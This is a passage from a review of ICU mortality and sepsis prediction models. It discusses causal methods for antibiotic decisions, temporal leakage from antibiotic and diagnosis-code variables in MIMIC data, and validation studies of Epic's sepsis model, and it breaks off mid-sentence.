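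Nobody needs a model to decide whether to treat septic shock, so the shortage is less of a problem. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* (2025) recommends including only patients for whom neither option is clearly harmful, as a real trial would. For antibiotics, these might be patients with possible sepsis but no shock, whom the guidelines allow doctors to investigate for up to three hours. Doctors disagree about such patients, so the data contain both choices, and a prediction could be of some use.

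A Turkish study found another source of comparison patients. *Emulating a target trial of early compared with late initiation* (2026) covers bloodstream infections that patients caught in 22 hospitals. It compares those who received a drug that worked against their bacteria within 24 hours with those who did not. Some patients in the second group had presumably received an antibiotic to which the bacteria were resistant. Doctors often have to prescribe before they know about resistance, so this difference should depend less on how ill the patient looked than a decision to give no antibiotic at all would. (It could still be confounded, because patients who have been ill for a long time are more likely to carry resistant bacteria.)

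Consistency means that the treatment is defined well enough for the observed outcomes to show what would happen under it. "Any antibiotic" is too broad to meet this condition because it covers both a single preventive dose and two weeks of meropenem. Smit and colleagues make a similar complaint about a study that compared patients who received antifungal drugs at some point during their stay with patients who never did, a comparison that doesn't match any decision a doctor makes.

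### An emulated trial of antibiotic timing

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. Rafalko (2026) did this in *The clinical epidemiology of sepsis* to study whether antibiotics within three hours of sepsis onset reduce deaths among patients with suspected sepsis in the Boston database.

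Cloning with censoring and weighting starts by copying each patient once for each strategy. Researchers might assign one copy to start antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis and the other to start later. If the patient receives antibiotics at one hour, they stop following the copy assigned to start later, because its record no longer fits its strategy. If three hours pass without antibiotics, they stop following the copy assigned to start early. They then give more weight to the remaining copies that resemble those they dropped.

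Copying each patient into both groups solves the immortal time problem. A patient who dies after two hours without antibiotics has not yet deviated from either strategy, so the death counts in both groups. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* included only treated patients, so it would have left that patient out.

Rafalko found that early antibiotics made no significant difference to mortality at 7 or 30 days in the whole group, but among patients on vasopressors, early treatment was associated with lower mortality at 7 days. This fits the nine-hospital study by Rhee and colleagues, in which delay was most harmful in shock. Rafalko's results also differ from the pneumonia study's finding that patients treated early died more often, as we would expect if better adjustment had removed some of the confounding. But the two studies covered different patients and measured time from different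 starting points. The results of emulated sepsis trials also depend on how researchers date the onset of sepsis. If they date it partly by the antibiotic order, the treatment helps determine when follow-up begins.

In the same dissertation, Rafalko also used inverse probability weighting to study patients whose cultures grew no bacteria. Stopping antibiotics within 96 hours was associated with lower odds of death at 30 days, and earlier stopping with a larger reduction. Stopping may help some patients, but doctors also stop antibiotics when a patient is recovering, so it would be unwise to model the whole association as the effect of stopping.

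### Simulating a patient's future

Several projects in 2026 have tried to predict what a change of treatment would do in intensive care. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 127,332 ICU patients from one Massachusetts health system. The model continues a patient's record one event at a time, much as a language model continues a text. The researchers generate 50 possible futures and count how many contain the outcome being predicted. To simulate a change of treatment, they add an order to the record and generate the futures again.

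The model forecast about as well as the best of 144 conventional set-ups, but its predictions about treatment were much less reliable. For patients with high potassium, an order for insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the predicted chance of an acceptable reading by 1.8 percentage points. An order for potassium chloride, which increases potassium, also raised that chance, by 1.3 points. Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, slightly reduced the predicted chance of an adequate blood pressure. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to confounding by indication.

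The model had still learned something about drugs. It predicted all four side effects that the researchers had chosen in advance. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect any of the measurements, barely changed the forecasts. Doctors rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects, so confounding by indication distorts predictions of side effects much less.

Lyu and colleagues also tried a standard model that included treatment as an ordinary input, and switched that input on and off. It did worse, predicting that norepinephrine would cut the chance of an adequate blood pressure by 14.7 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting also gave an estimate in the wrong direction, but both choices were plausible in only 113 stays, and the interval ran from a fall of 47 points to a rise of 2.

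The model's predictions about deaths were compared with two randomised trials. They agreed with one that had found no effect, but this is weak evidence for the model, because no single order changed its predicted mortality by more than 2.5 points. In the other trial, a steroid reduced the death rate among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third, whereas the model predicted a reduction of 5%. None of the scenarios involved a choice about antibiotics.

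Researchers can't normally check a predicted treatment effect for an individual, since each patient follows only one course of treatment. To make such a check possible, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, added simulated doses with known effects to real ICU records. They then tested whether 16 standard methods could predict the effect of a dosing pattern that no patient had received. None did better than assuming no effect for anyone. This was a deliberately hard test of positivity, but a method given the general form of the simulated responses recovered 30–40% of the variation in effects. Outside knowledge of how a drug works could therefore make up for some of what the records lack.

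The approach can also apply to decisions other than which drugs to give. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) estimates deaths under different rules for when to discharge patients from the unit. Under one rule that discharged patients very early, deaths in the ICU fell from 6.2% to 3.6%, while deaths after discharge rose from 12.9% to 14.4%. Part of the fall is inevitable, because patients who leave sooner have less time to die in the unit. A model of ICU mortality alone would have made this rule look better than it was.

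### Borrowing the effect from a trial

Developers can estimate the effect of treatment from different data than they use to estimate risk. In a 2021 commentary, Sperrin and colleagues favour taking the effect from outside sources, such as randomised trials, and using it to adjust an ordinary prediction. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) takes a related approach to preventive drugs, modelling their effects through risk factors that are already inputs, such as blood pressure. This keeps the predictions consistent from one visit to the next. This second approach would be hard to apply to antibiotics, because no single routine measurement captures their effect on survival.

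The BALANCE trial estimated the effect of treatment length in patients with bloodstream infections. A model that used this estimate would give similar patients nearly the same risk of death with 7 days of antibiotics as with 14. No comparable trial has tested the decision to start antibiotics in septic shock.

### How often do ICU mortality models use this approach?

ICU mortality models that estimate risk under a specified treatment appear to be rare, although there seems to be no published count. In 2024, van Geloven and colleagues wrote that prediction researchers seldom used causal methods. They cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict death in patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used data only from patients who had received the treatment, but the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors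 decide whether to start it, which would also require estimating the risk without it.

Causal methods are more common in studies of treatment effects. Of the 79 ICU studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed, 42 used inverse probability weighting and 46 had death as their main outcome. Only four were about antimicrobial drugs. These studies mostly test whether a treatment works rather than predict a particular patient's risk with or without it.

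Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) defend non-causal prediction models in *Precision psychiatry*, replying to an article that called such models potentially futile or even harmful. They consider this criticism overstated because the models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, not to show what an intervention would do. Their argument concerns psychiatry but applies equally to forecasting deaths across an ICU, where a causal model would add assumptions without providing information that the forecast needs.

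Neither of the simpler models compares treatment options, so a doctor using one to decide about antibiotics would have to guess how treatment changes the risk. A causal model estimates this effect explicitly, but the estimate can still have the wrong sign when severity is missing from the chart. Before using a causal model to guide treatment, a hospital would need evidence from outside the records, ideally from a trial in which only some doctors received the model's predictions.

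## Was the antibiotic record available when the prediction was made?

Temporal leakage is an error on all three views, but antibiotic variables often cause it by accident because the obvious ways to summarise a course of treatment cover the whole course, including any days after the prediction.

### Total hours of treatment

Suppose two patients have the same age, blood pressure and lactate 24 hours after reaching the ICU, and both started a planned seven-day course of meropenem at hour 6. One dies at hour 30. The other finishes the course at hour 174 and leaves at hour 240. A model predicting at hour 24 should give them the same risk, because nothing known by then distinguishes them.

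| Antibiotic variable | Patient who dies at hour 30 | Patient who leaves on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of treatment by hour 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Hours of treatment over the whole stay | 24 | 168 |
| Share of the stay on treatment | 80% | 70% |

A patient who dies after 24 hours of antibiotics has a total of only 24 hours because death cut the course short. A model trained on whole-stay totals can learn this pattern and "predict" deaths that nobody could have foreseen at hour 24. Dividing by the length of the stay doesn't fix the problem, because the length is also unknown until the patient dies or leaves.

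The effect on the AUROC can be large. Take 100 patients who all look the same at hour 24 and all have the same seven-day plan. Ten die before they finish the course, ten die after finishing it, and 80 finish it and survive. No honest model can rank these patients better than chance, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Ranking them by total antibiotic hours, with the shortest totals as the highest risk, gets 800 of the 1,600 pairs right and ties on the other 800. The AUROC is 0.75, and all of the improvement comes from the future. (Real courses vary in length, and some survivors stop early because they turn out not to have an infection, so the totals would normally reveal less.)

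The leak can also reverse the association between antibiotics and death. At hour 24, more treatment tends to indicate a sicker patient, but over the whole stay it can look protective because of immortal-time bias, as in the Boston pneumonia study.

A yes/no flag for any antibiotic during the stay has the same fault, though it is harder to spot. If neither patient had received an antibiotic by hour 24, the one who died had only six more hours to receive one. The other had nine days and might have needed treatment for pneumonia on day 5. A "yes" would then show that the patient was alive on day 5. But for someone who becomes septic on day 6 and dies on day 8, a "yes" reflects a deterioration that had not happened by hour 24. The flag can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on which kind of patient is more common.

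Some variables leak later information even when the dose was given before the prediction. One is whether the patient received a drug that worked against the bacteria. Laboratories often report a positive culture more than a day after the blood is drawn, as Albu and colleagues point out, so at hour 24 the doctor may not know whether the first drug was the right one.

Lasko and colleagues describe a related mistake in sepsis models. Researchers sometimes use the records of patients with sepsis only up to its onset, but everyone else's up to discharge. A model can then identify the patients without sepsis by events that usually happen near discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator. Similarly, a mortality model that uses whole stays could identify survivors by a switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, which doctors often make when a patient is recovering.

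### A recent model that uses total antibiotic hours

*The detail process of variables selection for prediction model construction*, a supplement to an August 2026 preprint, explains how researchers chose 15 inputs for a model. They ran several selection methods, pooled the selected variables, and ranked them with a random forest. Total antibiotic hours had the highest importance score (30.1), followed by length of ICU stay (28.9) and lactate (28.7). In an earlier step that used a different method, length of stay scored 323, antibiotic hours 69, and the next variable, highest heart rate, 27.

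The two totals look like a clear case of leakage, but the supplement gives neither the outcome nor the observation window. The outcome may not be death. If the model predicts death during the ICU stay, both totals leak. If it predicts something that happens after patients leave the ICU, and makes its prediction as they leave, both totals are already known. "Total antibiotic hours" could also mean the total up to the time of prediction, which would be acceptable whenever the prediction is made.

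Length of stay is harder to justify as a predictor. At a fixed prediction time, such as hour 24, every patient has been in the unit equally long, so time spent there so far could not help to rank them. Its importance in the model implies that the researchers made predictions at the end of the stay, made them at different times for different patients, or illegitimately used information from the future.

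When an input is surprisingly important to a model, that is a good reason to check when it was recorded. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bloodstream infection, in which the most important input is a history of bloodstream infection. The current infection may have been recorded as part of that history.

### Which time does the database record?

A variable restricted to the first 24 hours can still include later treatment if researchers use the wrong timestamp. MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, records drugs in several tables. The *prescriptions* table lists what doctors prescribed, with start and stop times. The *pharmacy* table covers the prescriptions that the pharmacy filled and adds the times staff entered and verified them. Neither table makes clear when a patient received the drug, as a researcher noted in *How can we accurately determine when medications were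 administered in MIMIC-IV*, a discussion on a forum for MIMIC users.

The electronic administration record is the best source for checking whether the antibiotic record was available at prediction time. According to MIMIC's documentation, nurses create it by scanning barcodes on the medicine and the patient. Each entry can include the scheduled time, the charted time of the dose, and the time the system stored the entry.

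The hospital introduced this system between 2011 and 2013, but the database includes patients from 2008 onwards, and some of them have no administration record. If a researcher codes a missing record as "no antibiotic", the flag partly reflects the year of admission.

Intensive care infusions are recorded in a separate table, with start and end times. In *Questions about the Inputevents table [MIMIC-IV]*, another user reports that some of its records appear in neither the administration table nor the prescriptions table, and asks which to use. The user also quotes the documentation's rule that a bolus, a dose given all at once, counts as lasting one minute.

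The choice of table can greatly change a variable's value. A week of meropenem every eight hours lasts 168 hours when measured from the start of the prescription to its end. The infusion table gives a total of 10.5 hours if each of the 21 doses is a half-hour infusion, or 21 minutes if nurses give each dose as a bolus. The variable "hours of antibiotics" is not really defined unless the paper names the table.

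### When an order date stands in for a dose

In MIMIC-III, the previous version of the database, the start column for drug orders can hold a time of day but contains only dates. Every antibiotic therefore appears to start at midnight, according to the notes in *suspicion of infection*, a script that adapts MIMIC-IV code for MIMIC-III. MIMIC-IV replaced the start date with a start time. MIMIC's *The prescriptions table*, which describes the MIMIC-III orders, also warns that the table does not show whether anyone later cancelled an order.

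Suppose a patient enters the ICU at 08:00 on Monday, and a model predicts mortality at 08:00 on Tuesday. The doctor orders meropenem at 14:00 on Monday, gentamicin at 07:00 on Tuesday, and vancomycin at 15:00 on Tuesday because the patient has become worse. If the record keeps only the dates of these orders, the time of day that researchers fill in determines which antibiotics the model uses. The model may then wrongly include vancomycin or leave out gentamicin.

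| Actual order | Filled in as midnight | Filled in as noon | Filled in as end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meropenem, Monday 14:00 | Included | Included | Included |
| Gentamicin, Tuesday 07:00 | Included | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out |
| Vancomycin, Tuesday 15:00 | Wrongly included | Left out | Left out |

Setting the order time to midnight gives the model an order that the doctor placed seven hours after the prediction, in response to a deterioration that had not yet occurred. Albu and colleagues suggest the end of the day as the conservative choice. It loses some information that was available, as with the gentamicin, but it excludes orders placed after the prediction. They also allow a typical time, such as noon, if staff place nearly all their orders before then. That would be riskier for a model that runs in the afternoon, which at 13:00 on Tuesday would already include the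 vancomycin.

A midnight timestamp also makes the time to first dose wrong. The patient waited 6 hours and 40 minutes for meropenem, but the data would show that it was started eight hours *before* ICU admission. A researcher could easily mistake this for treatment in the emergency department.

When the recorded times are accurate, mistaking an antibiotic order for a dose usually does less damage. The median gap between order and dose was 0.6 hours in *The association between antibiotic delay intervals and hospital mortality*. A gap that short would seldom affect a model that makes one prediction at hour 24, but it could affect one that updates every hour.

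The gap between suspicion and treatment is longer. According to figures from the Royal College of Anaesthetists in Britain, the median time from first suspecting sepsis to the first antibiotic was 2.6 hours, and a quarter of patients waited about six hours or more. If researchers assume that treatment began when a doctor first suspected infection, they will place many doses hours too early.

Stop times need even more care than start times. When a doctor orders seven days of meropenem on Monday, the system may show a stop time on the following Monday. If the doctor ends the course on Thursday, the system may replace the planned time with the actual one. Albu and colleagues warn that extracted timestamps can reflect the last change to an entry, and that hospitals rarely extract the full history of changes. A researcher calculating Tuesday's planned length of treatment could therefore unknowingly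 use Thursday's decision.

Even a precise-looking time can be wrong. In another of their examples, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software records the scheduled time of 08:00. A model trained on that record would use the task as if it were in the record at 08:00, over an hour before it happened and three and a half hours before the nurse entered it. Many entries on the exact hour are a warning sign. Barcode scanning should make this error less common for drugs.

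Albu and colleagues recommend that developers date a model's inputs by when the information entered the system, and its outcome by the clinically relevant time. For example, a blood test becomes an input when the result arrives, but a researcher who dates kidney failure by that test should use the time when the nurse took the blood. For antibiotics, the time when the system stored each administration entry is the safest choice for checking whether a dose was available to the model.

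### Decisions to stop treatment

Some records are available when the prediction is made but still reveal the outcome. Suppose the doctors and family of a dying patient agree to stop treatment and keep the patient comfortable. At 20:00 a nurse stops the meropenem and norepinephrine, and an hour later the team disconnects the ventilator. At 22:00 a model predicts a 97% risk of death, and the patient dies before midnight. Every input was in the system at 22:00, but the prediction only reflects a decision that everyone at the bedside already knew about.

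The end of an antibiotic course is ambiguous by itself, but much less so if norepinephrine and ventilation stop on the same evening, and a flexible model can learn that combination. Removing the antibiotic variable would make little difference here, since the model could still infer the decision to withdraw treatment from the other two records.

Albu and colleagues classify this as label leakage, meaning that a model's inputs contain information about the outcome. They suggest counting contact with palliative care, or transfer to it, as an outcome event along with death. The model then has to identify the patient before the decision, but it no longer predicts only death. Some patients see a palliative care team and go home, and hospitals differ in how readily they call one. Developers could instead keep death as the outcome and stop making predictions once comfort care begins.

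Whether the comfort care decision should count as leakage depends partly on the model's purpose. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* gives examples of both appropriate and inappropriate label leakage, and lists the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions as things for developers to consider. Cadence, or how often the model makes predictions, could matter a lot for comfort care. If a model runs every hour and treatment stops 12 hours before death, that patient adds 12 very easy predictions to the test results. A model that runs once, at hour 24, has such an easy prediction only for patients whose treatment stopped on the first day.

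Applicability matters too, since a patient who is already receiving comfort care doesn't need a warning score. But a manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow should use the information. (These are applications of the framework's terms to comfort care, not examples from the paper.)

### Diagnosis codes in mortality models

The best measurements of how mortality models use information recorded after the prediction time concern diagnosis codes, not drugs. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan and colleagues used 422,534 admissions from the Boston database, 2.0% of which ended in death. They trained three kinds of model on diagnosis codes from earlier admissions and tested them on later ones, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and medication.

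All three models (logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees) had an AUROC of about 0.97.

The most influential codes explain these high scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The most important code in the XGBoost model was for do-not-resuscitate status. A doctor may write that order on the first day or an hour before death, but the code has no timestamp, so the model's data don't show which. A superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th. Ramadan and colleagues think that when staff bother to document something so minor, the patient is probably stable.

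The figure of 0.97 is not the size of the leak, because some codes record chronic conditions such as diabetes, which doctors usually know about on admission. The study did not measure these codes separately. Many of the patients were also never in intensive care, which makes the group easier to rank.

Other researchers often make the same mistake. Ramadan and colleagues searched for prediction studies based on the Boston data, in order of citations per year. Of the 92 studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes, which the database's documentation warns against. They suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, where outsiders can't check, but they have no evidence for this. They also did not retrain the 37 models without the codes, so the study doesn't show how much the error improved each published score.

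The flag that marks a diagnosis as "present on admission" has the same problem as the codes, because coders assign it after they have coded the diagnosis. Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction time in advance, using only data that the system had stored by then, and stating in the paper when each type of variable became available.

Antibiotic records should be easier to correct, because most have some kind of time attached and researchers can cut them off at hour 24. Antibiotic variables also identify deaths less directly than a code for brain death does, so the 0.97 is a poor guide to how much a model could gain from total antibiotic hours.

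### Removing length of stay from a mortality model

Length of stay is a closer parallel to total antibiotic hours, because both keep growing while the patient remains alive in the unit. When Uddin and colleagues audited their own model in August 2026, removing total ICU stay lowered its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.834. The AUROC of a simpler version fell from 0.840 to 0.820.

The drop in score may not be due only to the leak, because the researchers also rescaled the remaining patient characteristics, which the earlier model had used in raw form. They say the result therefore "bounds rather than isolates" the effect of the leak. Even that seems too strong, since the drop would be a bound only if we knew whether the rescaling had raised or lowered the score.

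The leak is only about 0.02, even though the variable depends on the future, because patients with the same length of stay can have different outcomes. Of two patients whose stays end at hour 60, one may have moved to a ward and the other may have died. Longer stays were associated with death in this cohort, but too weakly to identify who died.

The audit also provides a little evidence about drugs. The earlier model included medication given in the first 48 hours, and removing it made no detectable difference to the ranking. Uddin and colleagues left medication out of the corrected version, partly for that reason and partly because they could not match drug records between the Boston data and the outside hospitals. The test covered all drugs together, only before the prediction time, in a model that still contained the leaked length of stay. It did not measure the effect of counting antibiotics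 over the whole stay.

### Using the first 48 hours or the whole stay

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, May 2026) compared three sets of inputs for predicting death in hospital, using patient records that ran to the end of the stay. The first was a count of each kind of coded event, such as a high troponin result or a dose of a sedative. The second was the internal values of a model that reads these events as a sequence, and the third was a "sparse" version of those values, designed to be easier for people to interpret. The table gives the AUROC for each.

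| Inputs | Boston, first 48 hours | Boston, whole stay | Other US hospitals, first 48 hours | Other US hospitals, whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.827 | 0.855 |
| Internal values | 0.914 | 0.975 | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Sparse values | 0.836 | 0.997 | 0.871 | 0.998 |

Every score rose when the models used data from the whole stay, and the score for the sparse values became almost perfect. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the inflation to events near the end of the stay, such as comfort-care orders, the withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of dying patients. They label the whole-stay scores contaminated and report them only for transparency.

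The late information also changed which method looked best. The sparse values performed best in both databases when the data covered whole stays. When the data covered only the first 48 hours, they performed worse than the internal values in both databases, and in Boston they also performed worse than simple event counts. A researcher who compared the methods only on whole stays would have chosen the wrong one for early prediction.

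The event counts are probably the most trustworthy row, because the researchers specify that they exclude the code for death. If the sequences behind the other two rows kept that code, it could explain their near-perfect scores. The score for the event counts rose by 0.081 in Boston but only 0.028 in the other hospitals, so inflation may depend heavily on what a hospital records near the end of life.

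Limiting the window to 48 hours protects a model only if the patients are still alive at hour 48. If a patient who died at hour 30 remains in the data, the window includes the death and the hours before it. Uddin and colleagues avoided this by including only patients who were still in the unit at the prediction time.

### Has anyone measured the leak from antibiotics?

No published study appears to have isolated how much antibiotic variables inflate a mortality model's measured performance when they include information from after the prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues measured the effect of diagnosis codes, and the audit by Uddin and colleagues concerned length of stay. Sainsbury and colleagues included antibiotics, but their whole-stay scores also used later laboratory results, other drugs and the withdrawal of care.

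*Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review of models for children, recommends that when antibiotic use helps define an outcome, as it often does in sepsis, researchers repeat the analysis with a definition that excludes it. This check would detect circular definitions, but it would not detect a mortality model that uses doses given after the time of prediction.

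The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could calculate antibiotic hours twice for the same patients, once up to hour 24 and once over the whole stay, then train the same model on each version and compare the AUROCs. They could repeat it with order dates in place of administration times. Until someone does this, readers have no standard amount to subtract from a suspect AUROC. If an early-prediction model includes whole-stay antibiotic totals, its developers need to recalculate them up to the prediction time and test the model again.

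## Does performance last before clinicians act, and where they prescribe differently?

Excluding antibiotic records from after the prediction time removes temporal leakage, but the model can still depend on clinical judgement. If most of its accuracy comes from doctors' orders, it should do much worse before those orders exist and in hospitals where doctors prescribe differently. Poor performance before the orders exist matters most to people who want a warning system, but poor performance in other hospitals matters even to those who only want a forecast, because they couldn't rely on the model there.

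Nearly all the evidence on the first point comes from one product, the Epic sepsis model. It predicts the onset of sepsis, not death.

### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals. Version 1 of its sepsis model is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model had 50 variables, including medication orders. These medication orders included antibiotics.

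Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated the onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use.

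At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 it caught, but not to the other 183. Epic told TechTarget in a statement that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed, and that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Finding those 183 patients is a real benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, or about 38 for each of them.

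### Scores before the first order

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well version 1 ranked patients before clinicians had done anything about sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same university, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a proxy for clinicians recognising sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

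They then scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis, so it is weak evidence about early warning. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 matters more, because the model ranked patients no better than chance once Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions that followed a clinician's first order. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, told Smith that the team suspects some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

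### How much of the fall is due to antibiotics?

Earlier predictions are harder for any model because less data is available. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders recorded at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To check this effect, Kamran and colleagues sorted the sepsis patients into five groups by number of orders. In every group the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, but the gap narrowed as orders increased.

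They also built a baseline model that used no orders at all, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so well over half of the Epic model's fall also happened to a model that couldn't see what doctors had ordered. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what clinicians' orders contributed. (It may be a little low, because worried staff also measure vital signs more often, which could help the baseline model after suspicion begins.)

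Even that 0.06 cannot be attributed to antibiotics alone. The AUROC was 0.55 when the researchers cut off predictions at the first antibiotic or fluid order, and 0.49 when they cut them off at the first lactate test or blood culture. Doctors usually order the tests first, so the second cut-off also leaves less data, and the lower AUROC may not mean that the model relied more on tests than on drugs. Kamran and colleagues suggest that the antibiotic input may explain the poor early performance, but they could not retrain Epic's model without it.

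The study also summarised each hospitalisation by its highest score, which is a problem because a patient who stays longer has more chances to get a high score by luck. In this cohort, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours.

To see how badly this could distort the result, suppose the scores were random numbers, drawn afresh each hour. If a patient with sepsis has 5 scores and a patient without it has 86, the highest of the 91 is equally likely to be any of them. The patient with sepsis would have the highest score in 5 out of 91 such pairs, for an AUROC of 0.05. Scoring whole stays would instead favor patients with sepsis, who stayed a median of 268 hours. With 268 scores against 86, the same random numbers would produce an AUROC of 268/354, or 0.76.

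Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the actual distortion must be far smaller. But it probably makes the 0.87 too high and the 0.62 too low, and it could explain how a model can score below 0.5 without being worse than a guess. (It is less clear what it does to the 0.47, since the researchers do not make plain whether they also cut off patients *without* sepsis at their first order.)

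Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured the effect in intensive care with a different sepsis model. They paired each patient without sepsis with a patient who developed it, and stopped counting the first patient's scores at the hour when the second became septic. This raised the AUROC calculated from each patient's highest score by 0.04 in Boston and 0.08 in Berlin. If the Michigan figure needed a correction of the same size, it would rise from 0.47 to about 0.55 at most, which is still poor.

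So version 1 gave the Michigan doctors very little warning that they didn't already have. The study is much weaker evidence that the antibiotic input caused this.

### Can a poor model still help?

In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested version 1's alerts in a Cleveland emergency department. They randomly assigned patients to usual care with or without the alerts. Among the 598 patients in the final analysis, those in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5).

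Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Contagion in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that the Michigan validation study measured the model's performance, when the useful measure is how well a physician performs using it.

A randomised trial is the right way to answer this question, but this trial did not test the model's predictions alone, because each alert also went to the emergency department's pharmacist. An alert may tell a doctor who already suspects sepsis nothing new, but the pharmacist can still use it to prepare the drug sooner. The main result is the time from arrival to the dose, so it can't separate faster recognition from faster delivery.

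Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the difference in hospital mortality was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The result also may not hold everywhere, since Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the same model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

The trial and the Michigan studies can both be right, because an alert that mostly repeats what the doctor suspects may still speed up care, as a checklist does. But the trial is not evidence that version 1 could find patients whom doctors had overlooked.

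### Version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, including those of patients seen only in the emergency department. Andrew Wong, the first author of the 2021 study, also led this one. The researchers took the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture as the sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

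| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | Before first antibiotic order | Before first order of any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

These drops are far smaller than the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Among the patients with sepsis whom the model caught, its score crossed the alert threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system. These results are the best evidence so far that a sepsis model can rank patients accurately before anyone acts.

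The researchers also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and version 2 had the higher AUROC at every site, both before the sepsis criteria were met and before the first order. This comparison is fairer than one between version 2's AUROC of 0.80 or more and version 1's 0.47 in 2021, which came from different patients and a different definition of sepsis. On the new patients, version 1's AUROC before the criteria were met was 0.65 to 0.84, although the model itself had not improved since 2021.

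The emergency patients also change the effect of using highest scores. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter without sepsis lasted only about five hours, so those patients had few chances to reach a high score by luck. These are the two systems with the highest AUROCs. (More of their sepsis also began in the emergency department, where it seems easier to predict, so the short stays may not be the main reason.)

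*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The team ran version 2 in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The first method gave about 6 false alerts for each true one, and the second gave about 24.

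The four-system study also reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours. These are well above 0.62, perhaps partly because of local training, since Tuttle and colleagues used the model as Epic supplies it. But the four-system study does not repeat this analysis for predictions made before clinicians' first orders. Its reassuring figures of 0.80 to 0.90 are all based on highest scores.

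### What changed between the versions?

It is tempting to credit the improvement to the antibiotics, since critics had complained about them and Epic had responded. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports company documents in which Epic planned to rely less on antibiotic orders. But Epic changed at least three other things at the same time:

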